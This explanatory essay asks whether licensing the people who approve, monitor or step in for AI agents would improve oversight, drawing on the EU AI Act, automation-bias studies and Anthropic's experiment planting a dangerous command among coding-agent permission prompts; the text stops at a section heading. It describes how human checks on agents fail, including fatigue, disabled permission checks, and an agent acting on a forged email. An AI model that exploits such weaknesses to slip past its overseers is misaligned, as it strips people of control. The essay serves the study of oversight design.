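# Would licensing the people who oversee AI agents improve oversight?

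## What a licence for overseers of AI agents would be

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running code, sending payments or driving a car. An overseer is a person who monitors an AI agent, approves or rejects its actions, or can stop it. A licence for overseers would be a permit that a person would legally need to do that work, as doctors and airline pilots already do for theirs. Its entry test would be meant to keep out people who cannot recognise a bad action when an agent proposes one.

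Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent asks an accounts clerk to approve a transfer of €48,000 to a firm that the manufacturer has paid every month for six years. The clerk sees the invoice, a matching purchase order, and a one-line note that the supplier's bank details changed that morning, and can approve or reject the transfer. The change may be genuine, or it may come from a forged email that the agent treated as real, in which case the money will be gone within the hour. The clerk should probably ring the supplier on an old number, but that takes ten minutes and forty more requests are waiting.

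A licence would affect this moment only indirectly, by changing who the clerk is, what the clerk has to learn beforehand, and what the clerk stands to lose by making a mistake.

### Approving, monitoring and stepping in

If a clerk must approve each payment an AI agent makes, the payment waits while the clerk is at lunch. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in this position a gate, because the process cannot produce its result without them. They call someone who monitors a running agent a switch, because the agent carries on by default and the person can only interrupt or correct it. They place the boundary between two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. On one step, the computer acts only if the human approves, and on the next, it acts unless the human objects within a short time. A distracted approver holds up good work, unless they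 approve it without looking, whereas a distracted monitor lets bad work through.

Another kind of overseer steps in when the agent asks for help. Remote assistants do this job for driverless cars, advising the car from a distance without steering it, and California has rules for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it a handover when a human takes over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence, and notes that the human must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. However skilled they are, people in this job never see the cases in which the agent should have asked for help but did not.

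One person can do all three. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs human confirmation to change lanes and picks its own route unless someone overrides it. It also brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though a human may have set the braking thresholds beforehand. A licence to "oversee the car" would have to cover quite different skills, and it would not help the person in the seat during emergency braking.

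Oversight also happens away from the live decision. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the AI tool performs. Both oversee the tool, so a law that licensed "the overseer" would have to specify which of them it meant or license both.

### Licences and the credentials that resemble them

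The terms "licensed", "certified" and "registered" differ in whether someone without the credential may still do the work. People use them loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about these proposals.

| Credential | What it is | Can people without it do the job? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Legal permission to do the job | No | A state licence to practise medicine |
| Certification | A credential showing that a person met a standard | Yes, unless a law or employer says otherwise | The tests that US car mechanics can take with the National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence |
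| Registration | A requirement to be on an authority's list, with no test of skill | No, but joining the list takes no skill | The lists of lobbyists that lobbying firms must file with the US Congress |
| Board certification | A credential in a medical specialty, from a private board, after training and an examination | Yes, as far as the law goes | Certification in internal medicine by the American Board of Internal Medicine |
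| Recertification | Renewal of a credential by further testing or study | Depends on the credential | The periodic knowledge assessments that certified US physicians take |

US medical boards call the last of these maintenance of certification or continuing certification.

Medicine combines several controls on who may practise. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a US clinician needs an accredited degree, passes in national examinations and a period of supervised training before getting a licence. The hospital then decides which procedures that clinician may perform there, and it can suspend those privileges over safety concerns. The state medical board can fine the clinician, order retraining, and suspend or revoke the licence. Somebody who proposes "a licence, like doctors have" may mean this whole system or only the examination. The two would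 cost very different amounts, and there is no reason to expect the same results.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard for overseers. It places duties on the organisations that develop AI systems, called providers, and those that use them, called deployers.

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider. Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

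Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It requires no licence or examination, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. The Act sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from that rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

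The accounts clerk's employer is the first to judge whether the clerk is competent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when firms have to document their human oversight, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. Bauer (2026) argues more precisely, in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, that the Act requires a human to be really able to override the system, but an authority can observe only procedure, such as whether the firm assigned someone and whether that person attended a course. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest here, but the point looks right, and this gap is the best opportunity the Act leaves for a credential. A good examination would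 let a regulator check whether an overseer has the ability the Act requires, though a bad one would only add another certificate to the firm's records.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Their original start date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as hiring, credit and education (Annex III of the Act), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). The wording of the two articles did not change. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

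Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and that the others were still in development.

One duty about people's knowledge does apply today, and its recent history is awkward for anyone hoping that Europe is on its way to licensing. Since February 2025 the Act has required organisations to attend to the "AI literacy" of staff who work with AI, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The July amendment weakened this duty. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee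 any specific level for any individual. A guarantee about an individual is what a licence is for. The lawmakers' reasons were that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed most on small firms, and both objections would come up again over a licence. (The amendment left alone the separate demand in Article 26 for competent overseers of high-risk systems, so it would be wrong to conclude that the EU has given up on competence.)

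For many agents, the literacy duty may be the only part of this that applies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, since that depends on whether the system is a regulated product or part of one, or whether its intended use is on the Act's list. An agent that ranks job applicants is on the list. The agent that pays suppliers probably is not, and if so, Article 26 does not require its owner to have a competent person, or anyone at all, approve payments. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems whose purpose is to run largely without humans.

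### Certificates for overseers

Private credentials do not have to wait for a legislature. PLENA's *AI Oversight Reviewer* is a certification for staff who review AI-assisted decisions and the actions of agents. Its six modules cover:

- the boundaries of AI-assisted decisions
- proof that a human review took place
- documentation of harm
- the authorisation and scope of agents, with review of the records of what they did
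- wording that will stand up in an appeal, and safe escalation
- annual renewal and policy updates

This is mostly training in keeping records. If the €48,000 goes to a thief, records can show the firm, its insurer and perhaps a court who approved the transfer and what that person checked. But the published outline describes no exercise in which a candidate has to find the wrong actions in a batch of agent actions. A clerk could finish all six modules and still approve the forged bank details, even while fully documenting the approval. PLENA says openly that its certificate is educational and not a professional licence.

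Deciding what a real test would contain is harder than it may seem. Gaube and colleagues, some twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that still need an answer. The AI Act leaves that question to deployers. Nobody in the debates described here has worked out a general licence for overseers in any detail, and the most developed licensing proposals would apply to other people or things.

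### Licences for engineers and for AI systems

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, wants to license the engineers who build commercial AI products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence before entering the field, follow binding technical and ethical rules, and risk their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's leading example is the AI tools built for COVID-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma traces failures like these to engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Sharma argues that a profession with its own standards would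 give engineers grounds to refuse such instructions.

Part of that reasoning applies to overseers, who may also need to refuse an employer who wants the queue cleared by five o'clock. But Sharma's licence governs work done before anyone switches the product on, and the clerk would face the same screen whether or not the people who built the agent held licences.

The other family of proposals would license the AI system itself, roughly as if it were a clinician. Eric Bressman and colleagues argued for this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. As Penn LDI summarises the article, the existing US approval route for medical software suits narrow tools from a single manufacturer but is poorly suited to a generative model that one company builds, another adapts and a third extends with plug-ins. Under their scheme, the system would pass "AI national board examinations" and then serve a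 supervised "residency" at an accredited centre. Its licence would list approved functions, patient groups and degrees of autonomy. The system would be retested each year on updated benchmarks, and a digital board could put it on probation or revoke its licence. For higher-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would carry the liability, but the clinician would need only an ordinary medical licence, with no extra test of skill at supervising AI. In later comments published by Penn LDI, Bergman, another supporter of this approach, asked Congress to create a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, that could certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

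The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that a US policy group wrote for state legislatures, goes further by creating a new kind of licensed healthcare provider, a company that delivers care through AI. It would require insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a post on Azra Bihorac's medical AI blog Nonalgorithmic, describes the September version. Under that version, a new company gets a provisional licence for two years and moves to a full one once its performance matches that of a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state takes longer than 90 days to decide, the company automatically gets the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. The physician it names as medical director is not automatically professionally liable for what the AI does. Earlier versions failed this year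 in Idaho and in Iowa, where *House Study Bill 766* would have set up a "board of autonomous medical practice" to do the licensing. Nurses and physicians in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from the US union AFT, fear that such a law would let AI take over work that licensed people now do and weaken protection for patients.

Under the Cicero bill, a licence can take the place of an overseer. The top category covers AI that diagnoses and prescribes with no human supervising each case. An overseer licence, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a person will be there and that their skill matters. Two bills could both provide for "licensed AI care" but differ on whether any human looks at the prescription.

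Even people who want to license the AI system itself use the word "licence" in different ways. Nonalgorithmic reports that the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 defines licensure as authorising an AI system for a defined clinical capacity, and expressly not as permission to practise medicine. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, rejects the comparison with clinicians more directly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) describes his argument that an agent is a product sold for profit, and that in one day it can affect the health of more people than any clinician can. He therefore thinks regulators should check the seller's claims independently and consider the conditions of use, namely which patients the agent serves and how it works alongside their doctors. On this view,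 human supervision is one of the conditions under which a product is safe to use, and some laws already take this approach by reserving certain decisions to licensed clinicians. However, a medical licence does not obviously show that a clinician is good at supervising an agent.

### Reading a proposal

"Licence" can mean many different things, so it helps to ask the same five questions about any bill or policy paper that proposes one for overseers.

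1. Whom does it cover? It might be the person who approves each action, the one who watches a dashboard, the one who answers when the agent asks for help, or the manager who decides how many requests each of them gets in an hour. The answer should also settle whether people already in the job have to qualify. Exempting them is known as grandfathering, and it can leave most of a workforce untested for years.

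2. What does it test? Knowledge of the rules, good record-keeping and the ability to find a wrong action in a pile of sound ones are separate things, and the last is the one that would have saved the €48,000.

3. Who sets the test? Sharma would have engineers police their own profession. The Cicero bill, by Nonalgorithmic's account, lets no rule materially narrow what an AI provider may do unless two thirds of a board that the governor appoints agree. For overseers the candidates include a state agency, a professional body and the companies that sell the agents, each with its own reasons to make the test harder or easier.

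4. What does renewal require? Gaube and colleagues note that AI systems change after release and that the time from development to deployment keeps getting shorter. An overseer who passed in January may by summer be supervising an agent that fails in different ways. Bressman and colleagues would rerun the AI's own benchmarks every year. A proposal that tests the human once and then asks only for a fee is weaker than that.

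5. What loses a person the licence? If a single missed fraud is enough, few sensible people will want the job. If nothing short of a crime is enough, the threat means little. The authority will also need evidence of what the overseer saw and did, and for high-risk systems the AI Act obliges deployers to keep logs for a minimum of only six months.

Answering these questions well requires some idea of what the licence is supposed to improve. Two numbers describe an overseer's performance. The detection rate is the share of an agent's harmful or wrong actions that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of the agent's sound actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Both are needed to judge an overseer, because a clerk who rejects every payment has a perfect detection rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

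Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments in a month, of which 10 are fraudulent. One clerk stops 7 of the 10 and also holds up 20 of the 990 good ones, for a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. A more suspicious colleague stops 9 but holds up 200 good payments, for rates of 90% and about 20%. The colleague catches two more frauds but makes 180 more needless checks, which take 30 hours at ten minutes per phone call. That time is clearly worth spending to stop two transfers of €48,000, but not two duplicate invoices of €50. Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight takes this into account by counting the severity of harms as well as their likelihood. They also observe that the result depends partly on whether the errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work, neither of which the overseer controls.

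Better oversight means stopping more harmful actions while keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate, set in advance according to how much harm a wrongly stopped action does. A clerk who spots forged bank details but lacks the authority to block the transfer hasn't prevented the fraud. A rule that only made clerks more nervous would lead them to stop more frauds but also more legitimate transfers, which could look like a success to anyone who counted only the frauds.

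## Why overseers miss errors, and what training and expertise change

A licence changes who the overseer is and what that person knows, but it does not shorten a queue of forty requests or supply a document missing from the screen. It can therefore improve oversight only where overseers fail because they lack skill or knowledge. That is sometimes the cause, but often a person who could have recognised the bad action did not look at it properly, could not check it, or had no power to stop it.

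### Approval fatigue with coding agents

Some of the best recent data on people approving an agent's actions come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands or changing files, and users almost always agree. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

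That alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect overseer would have approved them too. So Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

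Anthropic used these figures to argue for an automated check that now handles approvals by default, and a low human score helps that argument. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and engineers might read more carefully if their own database could be deleted. Still, ignorance is a poor explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because people don't forget which commands are dangerous in one afternoon. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

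The misses early in a session are harder to interpret. A tester who approved the dangerous command at that point may not have known it was dangerous, or may not have read it. A licence might well help with the first problem but would do little about the second. Researchers could separate the two by showing similar testers the same command on its own and asking whether it was safe. Anthropic reports no such test, and the result of one would be more useful to a legislator than the 13.6% figure.

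Claude Code users do object when they have something substantial to read. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous, so 39% is not a detection rate. Many users also turn the requests off, and an examination can't improve reviews they don't do. Anthropic found that 62% had told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or had used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

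### Rare errors, long watches and short deadlines

Suppose the clerk who stops 70% of frauds and about 2% of good payments moves to a firm with a better agent. Both firms make 1,000 payments a month. At the old firm, 10 of those were fraudulent, so the clerk stopped about 27 payments a month, 7 of them fraudulent. At the new firm, only 1 is fraudulent, so although the clerk is just as skilled, only about one stop in 30 catches a fraud. After 29 pointless phone calls, most people would start to call less often. The clerk also has little to learn from, because there are only about a dozen frauds a year and some are never discovered.

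Training can partly make up for the rarity of errors by giving people many to practise on in a short time. Errors will still be rare at work unless the employer adds known ones, called seeded faults, to the review queue.

People who monitor an agent without having to approve anything get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The decline among Anthropic's testers looks similar, but they were actively answering prompts. Monitors can also become complacent, meaning they check the automation too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Shorter shifts and fewer competing tasks look like better remedies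 than a certificate, and the employer controls both.

Overseers may also miss errors because they lack time. If the clerk rang the supplier about each of the forty waiting requests, at ten minutes a call, the calls would take almost seven hours. Training would help the clerk choose which three or four to ring about, but only if the employer allows time for those calls. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, observes that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

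The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an online experiment in which trained pathologists relied more on AI advice when they had to hurry, though professional experience seemed to reduce this reliance. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites another pathology experiment, in which the AI sometimes repeated a pathologist's own wrong estimate and so made the pathologist more confident in it. Time pressure weakened that effect. Extra time may therefore help little if people spend it finding reasons to agree with the AI.

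### Missing information and missing authority

Even a trained fraud investigator could not tell from the accounts clerk's screen whether the supplier's new bank details are genuine.

Agents make this worse because they act quickly and in many systems at once. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines auditing an agent's actions afterward, monitoring it while it works, and steering it by setting its task, limits and permissions before it starts. All three are necessary but limited. Steering looks the most teachable, because an overseer can learn which permissions an agent should never have and will still know this after reviewing fifty prompts.

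Overseers also check less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Training might change that attitude, but the effort depends on how the software is designed.

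Putting more evidence on the screen may make overseers more likely to accept errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of the wrong recommendations when the advice came without a source that they judged supportive, but only 35% when it came with one. The matching purchase order on the clerk's screen may have a similar effect, since it is real and reassuring but has no bearing on whose bank account will receive the money.

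Explanations from the AI do not reliably help overseers catch its errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of that advice did not remove the harm.

An overseer who spots an error may still be unable to act on it. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), lists three wrong assumptions that organisations make about human operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and will have "fitting intentions". Training mostly addresses the first. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. If a manager releases every payment that a clerk holds, the clerk will soon stop holding them. Further training would help the clerk recognise fraud but not stop it. The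 clerk needs a protected right to refuse, which a law could give to every overseer, licensed or not.

### Automation bias in novices and experts

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems because the system did not flag them, or to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both mistakes in novices and experts. They concluded that the bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. If that were true in every setting, there would be little case for licensing.

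Their review is from 2010, however, and covers the automated aids of that time. Later experiments on medical images suggest that expertise does give some protection, though how much varies widely.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. No real AI system produced the suggestions, so the experiment is less dated than most from before 2025. In the second experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

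| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The very experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed at all, but each figure for that experiment rests on only 30 readings. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop is a little misleading because it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, and the correct advice may account for some of the 80%. But the gap between novices and experts when the suggestion was wrong,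 19.8% against 45.5% correct, does not depend on that comparison.

The three groups performed almost identically before they received wrong advice. An exam with only ordinary mammograms and sound advice would have passed them all at about the same rate, without showing how differently they responded to wrong advice.

Outside medicine, the advantage of expertise looks smaller. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on judgements about tutoring. When the AI supplied a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's. When it supplied written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. Knowing that a system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts,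 followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

These studies could exaggerate how much harm the bias does in practice, because they have to include plenty of wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a real AI tool. In 5,264 readings with AI help, pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times and from right to wrong only 32 times (0.6% of readings). This is an excellent result for patients, but it doesn't measure how often pathologists catch the AI's errors, because in most of those readings the AI made none. A tool that is nearly always right can raise overall accuracy even if its users catch hardly any of its mistakes.

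Automation bias does not explain every mistake that people make with AI. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed fewer than half (45.5%) of the errors made with AI help to automation bias.

On balance, the evidence gives some support to selecting overseers who are good at the underlying work, but less than the table suggests. Radiologists weren't randomly assigned to long careers, so those who stay for decades may have been more careful to begin with. A licensing board also can't create experienced people to replace the inexperienced ones it excludes.

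### Which kinds of training have helped

The trial closest to what a licensing course would attempt took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions.

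The physicians with clean suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The faulty-set group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the clean-set group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they include the three cases where the faulty set gave sound advice. If the faulty-set group did as well on those cases as the clean-set group, it scored only about 62% on the other three. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

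The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by AI errors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because every physician had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may have halved the damage or made no difference.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI support may help doctors more when they also receive AI-literacy training. But all 60 doctors in one trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had received such training, so the trial can't isolate its effect. Overseers also mainly need to resist bad advice, which is a different skill from getting more out of good advice.

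Lectures seem to be a weak way to teach people to catch AI errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell when the AI had helped or misled them. This was a small pilot, but it is consistent with the chest X-ray result, and it suggests that a certificate consisting of an online module on automation bias may not help much.

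Training has helped when people experienced failures instead of just hearing about them. In a simulated process-control plant, participants who experienced rare automation failures during training checked the automation more thoroughly afterwards, though they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment is from the 2000s and used a much simpler aid than an AI agent, so it is evidence about a teaching method, but the same result may not hold for AI agents. It still somewhat weakens the conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias. There is a stronger case for publicly funding a course that hides wrong actions in realistic work than one that only explains what a wrong action is.

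Sometimes changing the task reduces over-reliance on AI where training could not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Participants who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance. But on the questions the model got right, they scored about 25 percentage points lower than people who saw its top two answers.

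### When the agent is better than its overseer

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. How would the doctors know when to overrule the system?

Suppose a system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80 correctly. Assume, for simplicity, that there are only two possible diagnoses and that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's. The two will disagree about 26 patients, and the system will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about 8. A doctor who overrules the system at every disagreement catches 8 of its 10 errors, a detection rate of 80%, but also overturns 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses, a false alarm rate of 20%. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Always overruling the system is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as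 much harm as a wrong correction. In practice, difficult cases are often difficult for both, which makes the trade-off worse.

Selecting overseers by examination can help as long as some candidates are better than the agent at the task. If a doctor who is right 95% of the time is one of them, they would correct more errors than they introduced, and an examination could identify them. Once the agent outperforms every candidate at the whole task, no pass mark will solve the problem. An overseer can then contribute only what the agent lacks, such as the knowledge that a particular supplier always announces new bank details by post.

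Past experiments fit this pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, most of them on systems that are now old. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Adding people made the results worse where the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains where it was not. *AI Consilium* cites a more recent randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

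### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

If overseers fail this often, requiring them could do harm. Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies demand. Second, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them, because a human is nominally in charge. Agencies and vendors get a false sense of security and can blame frontline staff when things go wrong.

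The second flaw can arise without bad faith. Wilson and colleagues point to EU data protection law, under which certain rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can put a decision outside those rights by adding a person, however little that person does. There is also some evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. A licensed human would presumably reassure them further, whether or not the licence improved oversight. Professional licences have not stopped some insurers' doctors and some lawyers from signing off automated work without checking it.

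Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

Gaube and colleagues reply that because oversight fails easily and is sometimes impossible, it should be designed properly, with suitable people, tools, time and responsibilities, and then measured to see whether it reduces harm. Experiments since 2021 mostly support the view that people can oversee AI effectively under some conditions. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice in one condition and 35% in another, which suggests that their performance depends on conditions that institutions can change.

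That reply does not resolve the second flaw Green identifies. A legislature could require a human overseer but never follow through on the measurement, and the requirement would still give a faulty system legal cover. Under Green's proposal, examinations could supply part of the evidence that an agency would owe the public. But a pass shows only what one person could do on the day of the test. The agency would still have to show that the same person catches errors late in the workday with dozens of requests waiting.

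### Losing the skill to check

A clerk who has spent ten years matching invoices by hand knows what a normal one looks like, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's matches may not. Automation researchers have for decades listed the loss of manual skill among automation's drawbacks, along with a weaker grasp of what is going on. Their experiments on how to prevent skill loss have given mixed results. Some found that people kept their skills better with a moderate degree of automation, while others found that a higher degree worked better.

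The concern that relying on today's AI erodes people's skills is plausible, but the evidence is still thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns, partly on the basis of opinion pieces and surveys, that trainees may lose the ability to generate and revise diagnoses on their own if they use a model just to get answers. The same review notes that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis in the short term, which is one reason a decline in unaided skill could go unnoticed.

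The experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong advice had gained their experience by reading images themselves. If overseeing an agent erodes skill, someone who spends ten years approving its readings might end up less skilled than when they started. A law that exempts long-serving overseers from testing, or renews their licences based on years served, could then keep licensing the very people whose skills have faded.

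A renewal test would therefore have to measure whether overseers can still recognise a wrong action without another AI system pointing it out. It would not need to make them do the agent's entire job by hand. An overseer who has forgotten how to process invoices but still notices a forged one has kept the skill that matters most for oversight, although someone will need to know how to process invoices if the agent fails.

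## How a credential could raise or lower the quality of oversight

Economists who study licensing describe four ways a credential can improve work. It can keep weak candidates out, make people train who otherwise would not, help buyers judge whom to trust, and give people in the job something to lose. For the accounts clerk, the first three affect whether the clerk can recognise forged bank details, but only the fear of losing the licence affects whether the clerk bothers to ring the supplier. A licence can also make oversight worse, mainly by leaving fewer people to do it.

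### Keeping out weak candidates

How much an entry exam improves the average overseer depends on how well scores predict performance at work and how many candidates fail. Suppose scores and performance are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and average performance rises in a straight line with the score. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, and r is the correlation between them, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

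1. Candidates who score x perform, on average, at r × x. If r is 0.3, people one standard deviation above average in the examination are 0.3 above average at work.
2. The average performance of everyone who passes is therefore r times their average score.
3. Let z be the pass mark, p the share who pass, and φ the normal density, which is the height of the bell curve. The average score above z is the integral of x × φ(x) from z upwards, divided by p. That integral equals φ(z), because the slope of φ at x is −x × φ(x).
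4. So average performance among those who pass exceeds the average of all candidates by r × φ(z)/p standard deviations.

| Correlation r | Share who pass, p | Pass mark z | φ(z) | Gain in average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | −0.52 | 0.348 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 98% | −2.05 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 1.0 | 98% | −2.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 |

Suppose candidates would catch 70% of frauds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An examination that fails three in ten candidates would raise the average among those who pass to about 71.5%. A firm that faces 120 frauds a year would then catch almost two more of them each year. If the examination failed only one in fifty, the firm would catch one extra fraud every five or six years.

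I think the last row of the table is the most important one for a legislator to see. It shows that even an examination that predicted performance perfectly would achieve very little if 98% of candidates passed it.

A high pass rate is a warning sign however good the test is. If nearly everyone passes, requiring the test can change almost nothing, even if people with better scores do better work.

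A stricter examination also excludes more people who would have done the job well. With r at 0.3 and a 70% pass rate, about 36% of the people who fail would have been better than average at the job. The formula also assumes that employers would otherwise hire at random from the same candidates. If they already turn away weak applicants, the gain will usually be smaller.

### Telling buyers whom to trust

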